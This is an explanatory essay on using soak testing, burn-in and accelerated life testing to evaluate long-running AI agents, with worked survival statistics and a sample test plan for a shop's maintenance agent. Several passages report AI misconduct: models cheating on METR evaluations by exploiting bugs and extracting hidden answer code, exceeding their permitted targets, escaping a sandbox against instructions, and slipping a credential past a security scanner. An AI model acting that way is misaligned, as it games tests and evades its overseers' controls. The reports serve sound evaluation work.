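# Soak testing, burn-in and accelerated life testing as models for evaluating long-running AI agents

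## Soak tests, burn-in and accelerated life tests: what they are

Soak testing, burn-in and accelerated life testing come from reliability engineering, the study of how long products keep working. Engineers use them when a product must last longer than anyone can wait to test it. In a soak test, they run the product continuously under realistic load to find faults that appear only with time. In burn-in, they run every unit before delivery so that the weak ones fail at the factory. In an accelerated life test, they test units under higher stress or heavier use, then use the failure times to estimate lifetimes in normal use.

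The time available for testing can be much shorter than the time a product will spend in service. In *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, Escobar and Meeker (2006) describe a communications satellite whose builders may have eight months to test components that will spend 10 or 15 years in service. People who test AI agents (language models that act in steps by calling software tools) now have a similar problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that act on their own "over hours, days, or even weeks", while the usual tests are short. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) puts the tasks in several widely used agent benchmarks at about 8 to 30 steps, compared with runs of a hundred steps in production.

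### What engineers learn from each method

The server behind an online shop may work perfectly for an hour and fail in the third because of a memory leak, which means the program keeps taking memory without giving all of it back, until none is left. A soak test would expose the leak, but testing single orders would not, since each order goes through correctly. Software engineers call this slow decline "software aging", although no part of a program wears out. In *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems*, Santos, Andrade and Natella (2025) ran applications written by language models continuously and found that memory use grew and responses slowed in all of them.

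*Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems* (2026) reports a soak test, in six runs of 36 hours each, of the software that runs language models for their users. A monitor recorded memory, processor load and open files on the host machine every five seconds, and the researchers applied a statistical test for a steady trend in one direction. Two of their precautions are worth copying. They fixed the list of indicators before they examined any long-run data, because with a long enough list something will drift by chance. They also converted running totals, such as bytes read and written, into rates per second, because running totals climb even in a healthy system. A test like this shows whether anything broke or drifted within 36 hours, but it provides no direct evidence about longer runs.

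Burn-in identifies weak units. Semiconductor Digest's *Revisiting the Path to Burn-in* explains that some phone chips pass the first quality check and fail soon afterwards, so the manufacturer has to find and scrap them before assembly. The textbook *Burn-In Testing* gives the definition from a US military standard, MIL-STD-883C, which describes a test that screens out "marginal devices", meaning those with defects that lead to failure under time and stress. The textbook also gives a second definition, in which burn-in combines electrical load with heat to speed up the ageing of a component. Burn-in can therefore involve the same heat as an accelerated life test, but its purpose is to sort units. Removing the bad chips improves the batch but not any individual chip.

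Engineers run an accelerated life test to find out how long a product will last. Escobar and Meeker give the example of a washing machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week, or 16 a day, half the bearings fail within roughly 10 months. The engineer does not have to wait for every bearing to fail, so the test gives useful results within weeks. Each hour of the test stands for 14 hours of normal use (112 divided by 8), a ratio called the acceleration factor. These figures hold only if a bearing survives as many loads when they come close together as when they come days apart.

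Engineers use "accelerated test" for two procedures with different purposes, which Escobar and Meeker distinguish. In a quantitative test, the engineer already knows which failures to expect and has some theory or long experience connecting the stress to those failures, so the results can support a predicted lifetime. In a qualitative test, the engineer shakes the product or cycles its temperature far beyond normal use to expose weaknesses, then changes the design. Escobar and Meeker consider it very risky, at the least, to predict life in normal use from qualitative results. They cite a company that spent heavily to remove a fault that appeared under high stress but would never have occurred in actual use.

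### Hazard rates and survival curves

Reliability engineers describe lifetimes with two related quantities. The survival curve, S(t), is the share of units still working after time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The hazard rate is the chance that a unit fails in the next unit of time, given that it hasn't failed so far. If 200 units are still working after twelve months and 4 of them fail during the thirteenth, the hazard rate for that month is 4 in 200, or 2% per month, regardless of how many units failed earlier. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares the hazard rate to a speedometer reading, which gives the speed at one instant and may be different at the next.

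For a wide range of mechanical and electronic products, a plot of the hazard rate against age is shaped like a bathtub. The rate starts high and falls quickly over some weeks or months, as units with manufacturing defects fail. It then stays flat for a long period, where most products spend most of their lives, and finally climbs as materials wear out. Burn-in takes products through the early period before customers receive them. An accelerated life test makes wear-out happen soon enough to observe. A soak test at normal speed covers as much of the curve as the schedule allows.

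On the flat stretch the formula for survival is simple:

S(t) = exp(-rt)

Here r is the constant hazard rate. The same fraction of the remaining units fails every hour, so a unit that has run for 400 hours is as likely to get through the next hour as a new one. The mean time to failure is 1/r, which people often misread as a time that most units reach. With a hazard rate of one in a thousand per hour, the mean is 1,000 hours, but only 37% of units last that long, and 61% last 500 hours. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) applies this formula to AI agents, with the duration of the task in place of the age of the unit.

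To allow for a hazard that changes, engineers most often use the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(-(t/s)^k)

The scale s is a length of time, and k is the Weibull shape. Survival falls exponentially with (age/s)^k, so 37% of units are left when the age equals s, whatever the shape. The hazard falls with age if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. If k is exactly 1, the formula reduces to the constant-hazard one, with r equal to 1/s. A single Weibull distribution therefore covers only one part of the bathtub curve.

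In NIST's example, car fuel pumps have a shape parameter of 1.5 and a scale parameter of 8,000 hours, and a typical car runs its pump for 800 hours a year. Five years of use is 4,000 hours, half the scale. Half to the power 1.5 is about 0.35, and exp(-0.35) is about 0.70, so about 30% of the pumps fail within five years. With the same scale and a constant hazard, 39% would fail in that time. The pumps' hazard rises with use, so more of the failures happen in later years.

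Engineers need failures to estimate any of this, and good products rarely fail. The precision of an estimated failure rate depends much more on how many units fail than on how many are tested. In NIST's comparison, a test in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 fail. A more reliable product is therefore harder to prove reliable, which is the main reason engineers raise the stress.

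### What an agent is, and why one long run differs from many short ones

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model together with the software around it, which developers call the harness. The harness consists of the prompts, the tools, the memory store and the loop that calls the model. It sends the model text, looks in the reply for a tool call, such as a request to run a program or edit a file, carries it out, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this loop as the core logic of Codex CLI, the company's coding agent. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the term "session" for the log of everything that has happened in a run.

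Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the tokens (words and pieces of words) that go into the model when it produces its next output. The context window is the most context the model can take in at once, and long tasks often outgrow it. One remedy is compaction, which replaces a long stretch of the context with a summary. In Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, the model writes this summary itself. Another remedy is to have the agent save notes and files to read in a later session.

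Each of these remedies requires choosing what to keep without knowing what later steps will need. Anthropic warns that irreversible choices of this kind can lead to failures. Suppose a user writes in hour 3 that the agent must not touch the billing records, and a summary made in hour 20 omits that instruction. In hour 200 the instruction has no effect on the model unless the session log still contains it and the harness restores it to the model's context.

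An agent's behavior can change between hour 1 and hour 400 even if the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) reports that agents with frozen weights declined across sessions as their memory drifted, and concludes that reliability depends on the whole harness, not the model alone. It also found that replies can stay well formed during the decline, so a tester who checks only whether the output looks right may miss it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that task lists, permissions, credentials and the agent's past effects on outside systems also carry over. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong file in hour 50 has to work without it from then on.

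This is why 500 one-hour runs are no substitute for one 500-hour run. Each short run starts with a clean record, so none of them tests how an agent performs at hour 400, with whatever the first 399 hours left behind. Similarly, an engineer who ran one load of washing on each of a thousand new bearings would learn almost nothing about wear. In 2026, during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, OpenAI staff saw failures that existing evaluations had not caught, and found that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. OpenAI advises that evaluations match the length of real runs. It gives no failure rates, so its account is evidence of a gap between evaluations and real use but doesn't show how large the gap is.

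A test result also applies only to the model and harness tested together. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early as it neared the limit of its context window, so Anthropic added context resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5, the next model it tried, didn't have this tendency, and the resets became useless.

### 500 hours to certify, 48 hours to test

Suppose a company wants to let an agent work unattended for 500 hours, just under three weeks, but the tester has only 48 hours. The tester can run many copies of the agent in parallel, and each run ends at its first failure. Can the tester draw any sound conclusions about the agent at hour 500?

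According to the military standard for testing electronic parts (*MIL-STD-883G Method 1005.8 Steady-State Life*), a life test under normal conditions should last long enough that its results do not merely reflect early failures, and a shorter test needs either accelerated conditions or a large enough sample.

A large sample is the easy part. A hundred copies running for 48 hours make 4,800 run-hours (a run-hour is one copy running for one hour), which is nearly ten times the 500 the company asks about. Say that 99 of the hundred copies get through. Leave aside the uncertainty that comes with a single failure, and take 99% as the true survival rate at 48 hours. What follows for hour 500 depends on the Weibull shape:

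| Weibull shape | Hazard over time | Survive 48 hours | Survive 500 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls | 99% | 97% |
| 1 | constant | 99% | 90% |
| 1.5 | rises | 99% | 71% |
| 2 | rises faster | 99% | 34% |

The same test result is consistent with an agent that almost always finishes and with one that fails two times out of three. Testing more copies would make the 48-hour figure more precise and, if enough of them failed, show the shape of the curve up to that point, but it would provide no data on what happens after 48 hours.

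The tester's other option is to accelerate the test by a factor of 500 divided by 48, about 10.4, which is less than the washing machine's 14. An engineer testing a chip would do this by heating it in an oven, because the Arrhenius law links temperature to the speed of the chemical reactions that age the chip. NIST requires that the failure come from a physical process that depends on the stress, so that units under high stress fail in the same way as in normal use, only sooner. This condition applies separately to each failure mechanism (the process that leads to the failure, as distinct from the symptom), and each mechanism is likely to have its own acceleration factor.

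No such law is known for a language model. A tester can feed an agent more work per hour, a longer record, faulty tools or contradictory notes, and it may well fail sooner, but no current theory gives the number of ordinary hours that one such hour replaces. Pan and colleagues think accelerated testing still applies to AI once engineers rethink what counts as a stress, and they suggest corrupted memory and injected faults among the candidates. But they would use these tests to see how a system degrades and whether its operators can detect, contain and recover from the failure, which is much closer to Escobar and Meeker's qualitative test than to predicting a lifetime. It is still unknown whether any stress can make an agent fail within the tester's 48 hours in the same way it would have failed in week three, and at a rate that someone can measure.

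## Stating what must last, for how long, and on which clock

Before anyone can test whether an agent lasts 500 hours, the company has to define failure. Pan and colleagues accept a reliability claim only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions (the "operational envelope") and evidence that matches both. They advise engineers to document all three in a "reliability case" before giving a system more autonomy.

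Suppose the company runs an online shop and the agent maintains the shop's software. It waits for error reports, finds the cause of each one, repairs it and puts the new version into service. The claim might then look like this:

| Part of the claim | Entry for the shop's agent |
|---|---|
| Failure of competence | A fault stays open for four hours without a call to a person; a repair breaks a page that worked; the agent stops before hour 500 |
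| Failure of conduct | The agent changes billing records, uses a credential that isn't on its list, or reports a test it never ran |
| Operating conditions | Up to 40 error reports a day, the shop's own tools, at most two calls to a person per day |
| Period | 500 hours from a clean start |
| Survival and confidence | At least 95% of runs last the period, at 95% confidence |
| Expiry | Any change of model, prompt, tool or permission |

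A 95% survival target means that at least 95 out of 100 runs should reach hour 500. If the test has 95% confidence, an agent whose true survival rate is below that target has at most a 5% chance of passing.

A reliability claim should define the operating conditions as carefully as the failures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's coding agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. A claim about "work on training runs" could be roughly right or badly wrong, depending on the mix of monitoring and launching. Task length made less difference. In October 2026 the agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

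### Competence and conduct

An agent fails in competence when it can't do the job, and in conduct when it does something it had no permission to do or gives a false account of its work. Pan and colleagues put these two kinds of failure at different levels of their diagnostic scheme, because an agent may follow its working routine perfectly and still act outside its authority. They also count it as a success when an agent notices it lacks the information to continue and asks a person. That seems right for a single decision, but an agent that asks every hour isn't working unattended, which is why the table has a limit of two calls a day.

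How well an agent performs tasks is a poor guide to whether it stays within its permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on a set of computer tasks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7%. OpenAI also gave both models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, and how much the 0% result proves depends on the number of attempts. With 59 attempts, for example, it would still be compatible with a true rate of 5%.

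GPT-5.6 Sol also shows what happens when one score has to cover both kinds of failure. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried in June to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an agent completes half the time. The model often cheated, which for METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

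| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Estimates from the same runs of the same model differ by a factor of more than 20, and the choice of estimate also changes how models rank. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out, 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR without data on several long tasks. Long tasks were already scarce, since only 31 of the 228 tasks had an estimated length of eight human hours or more when METR (2026) released this version of the task suite.

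METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer METR evaluation, but longer tasks alone wouldn't settle how to score cheating. A tester of the shop's agent would do better to keep two results, one for how long the agent can do the job and one for how often it breaks the rules. The first result still shouldn't credit a repair that the agent faked. Because each run ends at its first failure, a copy that fails at its job in hour 10 provides only ten hours of evidence about rule-breaking.

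The definition must be set before the runs start, because a tester who has read the records can usually find a reason to score a doubtful case either way. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking test that failed Claude Opus 4.5 for using a loophole in the airline's policy, although the customer got a better result. As a rule of thumb, Anthropic says two experts working separately should reach the same verdict. It also advises testers to check the outcome itself, such as whether a reservation exists in the database, rather than rely on the agent's report.

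This is harder when success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its researchers found none of the evaluations useful. Results also depend on how strict the pass mark is. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

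### Which clock to use

Engineers often measure life in units other than hours. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Reliability Demonstration Testing* (2021) accepts cycles of use, calendar time or mileage as the "time" in a test. The choice of unit can change which system looks more reliable. In Pan and colleagues' data from self-driving cars on Californian roads, Waymo's cars dropped out of autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Zoox's rate per 1,000 miles was about seven times Waymo's.

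For an agent there are at least five candidates:

| Clock | What it counts | Faults it suits | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall time | Hours on the calendar | Expired credentials, scheduled jobs | A faster agent does more work in each hour |
| Steps | Calls to tools | A small risk in every action | Listing a folder counts the same as deleting it |
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | Crowded context, poor summaries | Some models write far more than others |
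| Sessions | Fresh starts from saved notes | Bad handovers | Sessions vary in length |
| Human time | Hours a skilled person would need | Tasks beyond the agent's ability | Gives no running time for the agent |

The best clock counts whatever brings the fault closer. A washing machine's bearing wears with each load of laundry, so its life is best measured in loads. Wall time is a poor choice for comparing models because they work at different speeds. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes per computer task and GPT-6 Astra about 40. In 500 hours of continuous work, the older model would complete about 400 tasks and the newer one about 750. If every task carried the same risk of failure, the newer model would fail nearly twice as often per hour, even though both were equally reliable per task.

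METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon, which is stated in human time, measures the difficulty of a task, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon of "over 270 hours" therefore does not mean that the model can run for more than half of the 500 hours. METR also regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable with its task suite.

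The company is paying for hours of operation, so its claim must stay in hours. But the tester should also log steps, tokens, sessions and summaries, because these are easy to record during the run but hard to reconstruct afterwards. If failures cluster around the same number of summaries but are scattered in wall time, that is a first clue to their cause.

### Waiting, sequential work and new situations

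A 500-hour run is long for three reasons, and a tester who is short of time has to treat each one differently. The agent spends part of the run waiting and part of it on work where each step depends on earlier ones. It also meets many situations over the three weeks, some of them rare.

Some tasks consist mostly of waiting. *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, by Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, contains 100 of them, set in ten imitation websites. One asks the agent to watch a music feed and like a song when its lyrics mention a subway. A script releases the songs, emails and price changes at set times, whatever the agent does. The researchers slowed the script with a single setting to stretch the tasks from 10 minutes to 40. A tester with 48 hours would instead use a simulated clock to jump from one event to the next.

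Whether a simulated clock can fairly skip a wait depends on what the agent does during it. Maldaner and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 two ways to wait. With a "sleep" tool, the agent paused for some seconds and then checked the page again. With a "wait_for" tool, the software watched the page and called the model only when something new appeared. When the tasks became four times as long, the median cost rose about fourfold with sleep, from $1.17 to $4.65, and about doubled with wait_for, from $0.23 to $0.48. With sleep, the agent kept checking the page throughout the wait, and each check added to its record. A simulated clock that skipped the wait would remove those checks along with any harm they do.

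Cutting out the waiting could also hide failures that the waiting causes. In 20 of the tasks the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end. GPT-5.4 with sleep passed only 70% of these because it tended to give up early, while every other combination of model and tool passed at least 95%. An agent like that would fail the shop in a quiet week, and a tester who had cut out the quiet weeks would miss the failure. Even with wait_for, GPT-5.4 passed 75 of the 100 tasks at 10 minutes and 69 at 40, though a difference of six could be chance.

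No clock setting shortens work that must be done in sequence. In explaining its time horizon, METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they already tried. The shop's agent, too, can reach hour 400 only by doing the earlier work. Skipping the waits therefore fits the whole 500-hour run into 48 hours only if the agent is busy for less than about a tenth of the time. If it works for 120 of those 500 hours, the test still needs 72 hours more than the tester has.

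Parallel copies of an agent can divide up the situations to be tested. If one error report in a thousand has a format that confuses the agent, a hundred copies with ten reports each are as likely to meet it as one copy with a thousand, provided the agent's history makes no difference. The copies need different reports, because running one scenario on hundreds of copies mostly repeats the same result. METR found that on tasks of about the length of GPT-5's time horizon, the model succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

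### What plain running costs

With the claim written down, the tester can work out how much running would prove it without any acceleration. If each run survives with probability R, then n independent runs all survive with probability R^n. The test must pass an agent that falls short of R no more often than 1 - C, where C is the confidence. ASTM's guide gives the resulting number of runs, all of which must finish without failure:

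n = ln(1 - C) / ln(R)

To show 95% survival at 95% confidence, the tester needs 59 runs that all last the full 500 hours. These total 29,500 run-hours and take about three weeks even if the tester has enough machines to do them all at once.

With 48-hour runs, the tester has to assume a Weibull shape. Reliability Analytics, which has an online calculator for such tests, describes the method. The assumed shape and the requirement of 95% survival at hour 500 together determine the whole survival curve. The tester then replaces R in the formula with the curve's value at hour 48.

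Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the median run in a British government hacking test took about 15 hours and cost $168, or about $11.20 per hour. An agent that spends most of its time waiting would cost less per hour.

| Length of run | Assumed shape | Survival needed at end of run | Copies, no failures | Run-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
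| 500 hours | none | 95% | 59 | 29,500 | $330,000 |
| 48 hours | 0.7 | 99.0% | 302 | 14,496 | $162,000 |
| 48 hours | 1 | 99.5% | 609 | 29,232 | $327,000 |
| 48 hours | 2 | 99.95% | 6,338 | 304,224 | $3.4 million |

At a constant hazard (shape 1), only the total run-hours matter, so the 609 short runs need almost the same total as the 59 long ones. A large AI company could afford the $327,000. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, so about 136 such researchers would use that much in a day.

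The assumed shape matters far more than the price of a run-hour. ASTM calls a constant hazard the conservative assumption because a product that wears out normally takes less testing to validate. That holds when the test lasts longer than the required life, but here the test covers less than a tenth of it, and the effect reverses. If the hazard rises with shape 2, a constant-hazard plan uses only about a tenth of the copies needed. An example from the statistical software maker JMP uses 800 hours of testing to support a claim about 1,000 hours, with a shape of 3. In a test without failures, stopping at 800 hours would require roughly twice as many units as testing for the full 1,000. With the same shape, stopping at hour 48 of 500 would require about 1,130 times as many as testing for the full 500. The company in JMP's example takes its shape from earlier studies of similar products, and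 ASTM cites long experience with bearings, but estimates for agents are few and recent.

A test that allows no failures also often fails good agents. An agent whose true chance of surviving 500 hours is 99% has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 runs without a failure. For the same claim, ASTM's tables allow one failure in 93 runs or two in 124, which raises the agent's chance of passing to 76% or 87%. For conduct, 95% is probably too low a standard, since it would let the agent get into the billing records in one run in twenty. Showing 99.9% survival takes 2,995 full runs without a failure and would cost nearly $17 million.

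Running more copies of the agent won't reveal a fault that appears only after the test ends. Suppose the shop's harness tidies the agent's notes once a week and deletes the instruction about billing records. The hazard from this fault is zero until hour 168, so all 6,338 copies would pass at hour 48. Those passes wouldn't cast doubt on the assumed shape either. ReliaSoft's *Design of Reliability Tests* warns that a test without failures can't show engineers that they misjudged how the failure rate behaves. A tester who knows about the weekly job can set the clock forward and catch the fault. If the harness tidies the notes only when they reach a certain size, changing the clock won't help, because the agent has to write enough notes first.

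## Running an agent for as long as the schedule allows

A 48-hour run can't show how an agent behaves in week three, but it can expose faults that a one-hour test would miss. In a soak test of ordinary software, the tester keeps the load steady and repeats the same few checks at fixed intervals. A busy program uses more memory than an idle one, so if the load is the same in hours 2 and 40, a difference in memory use probably comes from the running time.

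The readings matter even when nothing fails, because a fault can build up for a long time before it does any damage, as one did in a missile battery in the Gulf War.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A battery of Patriot interceptor missiles was protecting the nearby air base, but its radar looked for the Scud in the wrong place. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, traces the failure to a timing error that grew for as long as the battery stayed on. The battery had been running for over 100 hours, although its designers had expected it to operate for only a few hours at one location.

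The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to convert it to seconds. Because 0.1 has infinitely many digits in binary, the computer truncated it, which made each result too small by about one part in a million. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error was 0.34 seconds, and a Scud travels more than half a kilometer in that time.

Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* explains why such a small error did harm. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are wrong by almost the same amount, subtracting one from the other removes the error. When programmers adapted the software to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate time conversion but did not use it everywhere it was needed. As a result, one time in the subtraction was accurate and the other was not, which left the full error in the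 result. The update had turned a harmless flaw into one that got worse with running time, which is a good reason for a reliability claim to expire whenever the software changes.

GAO calculated how far the error moved the area that the radar searched:

| Hours running | Clock error | Shift of the search area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.028 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.069 s | 137 m |
| 48 | 0.165 s | 330 m |
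| 100 | 0.343 s | 687 m |

Two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data that showed a shift of 20% after 8 hours. The Patriot loses a Scud when the shift reaches 50%. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, the limit is 8 × 50/20, or 20 hours. Army officials never calculated this limit because they assumed other crews didn't run their batteries for that long. They warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. Switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

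The Patriot would have passed an 8-hour soak test that only checked whether it could still track a Scud. Measurements of the search area over the same 8 hours were enough to predict a failure at hour 20, because the error grows linearly and engineers knew how large it could get before tracking failed. The prediction also required recorded data, which the Army had to get from Israeli crews. US commanders had portable recorders but didn't use them, fearing that the recorders would shut the system down.

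### Starting the counter near its limit

Some faults give no warning, such as one in the Boeing 787 that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described in a safety order in the Federal Register (2015). The control units for the aircraft's generators contained a software counter that overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, which put the unit into a failsafe mode. If someone had switched on the four main units at the same time, all four would have entered that mode together and the aircraft would have lost all its alternating-current power, possibly in flight. Voltage and temperature readings could have been normal for the first 247 days.

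Boeing found the fault in laboratory testing. The FAA ordered airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days, at an estimated $85 each time, and *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) then required new software. Four units protect an aircraft against faults that strike one unit at a time, but these four had the same counter and could start at the same time. Parallel copies of an agent have the same weakness if they start together and use the same harness.

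Once engineers know about a counter, they can start it just below its limit instead of waiting for it to get there. Windows has a counter that returns to zero after about 50 days, and debugging versions start it one hour before that point (Raymond Chen, *When does GetTickCount consider the system to have started?*, 2014). Schmielau's *config option to debug jiffies wraps* (2001) offered the same for Linux, so that the counter returned to zero five minutes after startup instead of 497 days. The option was labelled "DANGEROUS" because it could make a computer unstable. In Schmielau's 2003 version, for a development release of Linux, the setting was always on, so everyone who started that release also tested it.

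The shortcut works because a counter stores only its current value, so one set to day 497 is in the same state as one that has counted up to it. But the shortcut tests only the limit that the engineers know about. Microsoft describes a separate fault in the same Windows function that makes the count fall to zero after about 776 days in some applications. A test that starts one hour before the 50-day limit would miss it.

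An agent's harness has limits, such as expiry dates for credentials or a maximum log size. A tester can find these limits in the code and settings and start a copy just short of each one. The agent's own record is harder to fabricate, because it would have to contain 400 hours of plausible notes, with the mistakes and omissions that this agent would have made.

### Software aging and its accelerated tests

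Ordinary software also ages as it runs. Trivedi (2021), in *Accelerated Life Testing (ALT) Applied to Software Systems*, attributes software aging to errors that build up inside a program or in the system around it, such as leaked memory or files that stay locked after use. Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995), in *Software rejuvenation*, proposed restarting aging programs from a clean state at quiet times, before they fail. According to Langner and Andrzejak (2013), developers usually discover aging only once the software is in production, because the failure comes long after the fault first takes effect.

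*Using accelerated life tests to estimate time to software aging failure* (Matias, Trivedi and Maciel, 2010) adapts the accelerated life test to a web server so that failures come sooner. Trivedi reports that the server, an old version of Apache, leaked memory whenever it produced certain pages, and that larger pages made the leak worse. The researchers chose three page sizes above the normal one and made seven runs at each. They measured life in requests instead of hours, and ended a run when the server process grew past 100 megabytes. Typical lives at the three sizes were about 9,300, 3,800 and 2,300 requests.

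The researchers fitted a Weibull distribution whose scale depended on page size. In this model, doubling the page size cuts the server's life to about a quarter. The model predicted a mean life of about 36,500 requests for pages of normal size. They then ran the server with normal pages, and it lasted 34,357 requests on average, about 6% less than predicted. The 21 accelerated runs took 105,600 requests in total, while 21 runs with normal pages would have taken about 721,000.

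The Weibull shape was about 19, far above the values in the earlier examples, so the failures came close together. Under the model, about two servers in a million would have failed by half the typical life. A tester who ran a hundred servers to that point would almost certainly see no failures, but the memory readings would show a steady climb toward the limit. *Accelerated degradation tests applied to software aging experiments* (Matias, Barbetta and colleagues, 2010) describes a related experiment that used measurements of the degradation itself and cut the time needed by a factor of about 685.

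These experiments succeeded with a fault the researchers already understood. They had confirmed the leak and found a load that made it worse before they tried to predict anything. Zhao, Jin and colleagues did much the same with a simulated online bookstore, varying how fast the program used up memory. The method assumes that load shortens the system's life, as Matias and Trivedi (2011) state in *Accelerated life tests and software aging*. This is less certain for an agent, because an agent can also get better at a job by doing it.

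### What long agent runs have shown

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) measured this kind of improvement on 134 tasks, from software engineering and scientific problems to office work and games. It gave each of five models three 12-hour runs at every task. It also tested four models for 28 hours on 80 of the tasks and two models for 72 hours on 18. The agents could submit work for scoring and learn from the feedback. The harness also scored the work at fixed intervals, without showing the agents the results, to track progress between submissions.

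Averaged over many tasks, the scores followed a smooth curve:

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^b)

Smax is the highest score the curve approaches, tmid is the time when it reaches half of Smax, and b determines how abruptly it rises. When the researchers fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the average scores for the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point out of 100. They also found that agents did better with one continuous run than with several independent attempts, so on these tasks the accumulated record helped more than it hurt.

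The curve can't show whether the agents also got worse in some ways, because S(t) is the best score so far and can never fall. Individual runs did include setbacks. The best score is the right measure for someone looking for a mathematical proof, who can keep the best version and ignore later ones. But the online shop runs whichever version the agent deployed last. If the agent repairs the checkout page in hour 20 and breaks it in hour 30, its best score stays the same while the shop loses orders. A soak test for the shop should therefore score the software's current state.

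A long run also gives an agent more time to get around restrictions. In its July 2026 account of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI describes an evaluation in which the model was told to post its results only to Slack, while the benchmark's instructions were to submit them to GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up. In another case, the model got a credential past a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

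A half-hour test would have ended before the model found the weakness in the sandbox. Nothing in this incident suggests that the model had deteriorated, and it might have broken out in the first minute if it had found the weakness then. A tester who looks only for signs of decline could therefore miss this kind of failure.

OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The model may behave differently in a replay, though, so a replay without misconduct could be luck. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access.

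An ordinary soak test tracks resource use, which may not reveal that an agent's work is getting worse. *ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) followed six agents for 15 days and argues that processor load, memory and error codes can look normal while the quality of the output falls. The claim is plausible, because a server can deliver a wrong repair as quickly as a right one. But the evidence is weak, since Liu was testing his own company's monitoring system and recorded only two episodes of decline.

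### A soak test for the shop's agent

A tester with 48 hours could use this plan:

| Part of the test | Setting |
|---|---|
| Long-running copies | 10, each with its own sandboxed copy of the shop |
| Load | 40 error reports a day per copy, different for each copy, with the same mix on both days |
| Checkpoints | Hours 0, 12, 24, 36 and 46 |
| Probes | 20 short tasks with known answers, the same at every checkpoint |
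| Control | Fresh copies that get the same probes at the same time |
| Logs | Every step and summary, resource readings, and a saved state at each checkpoint |
| End of a run | First failure under the written claim, or hour 48 |

The ten runs total 480 run-hours, which would cost about $5,400 at the earlier price of $11.20 per hour. The probes and the control copies would add to that cost.

Some probes should test skill, for example by asking the agent to repair a fault the tester has planted. Others should test whether the agent still follows its instructions. One might be an error report whose quickest repair would change the billing records. At each checkpoint, the tester should copy the agent's record, notes and files, give the probes to the copy and then delete the copy. The running agent would otherwise see each probe five times and might learn the answers, and a question about billing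 records could remind it of a rule it had forgotten.

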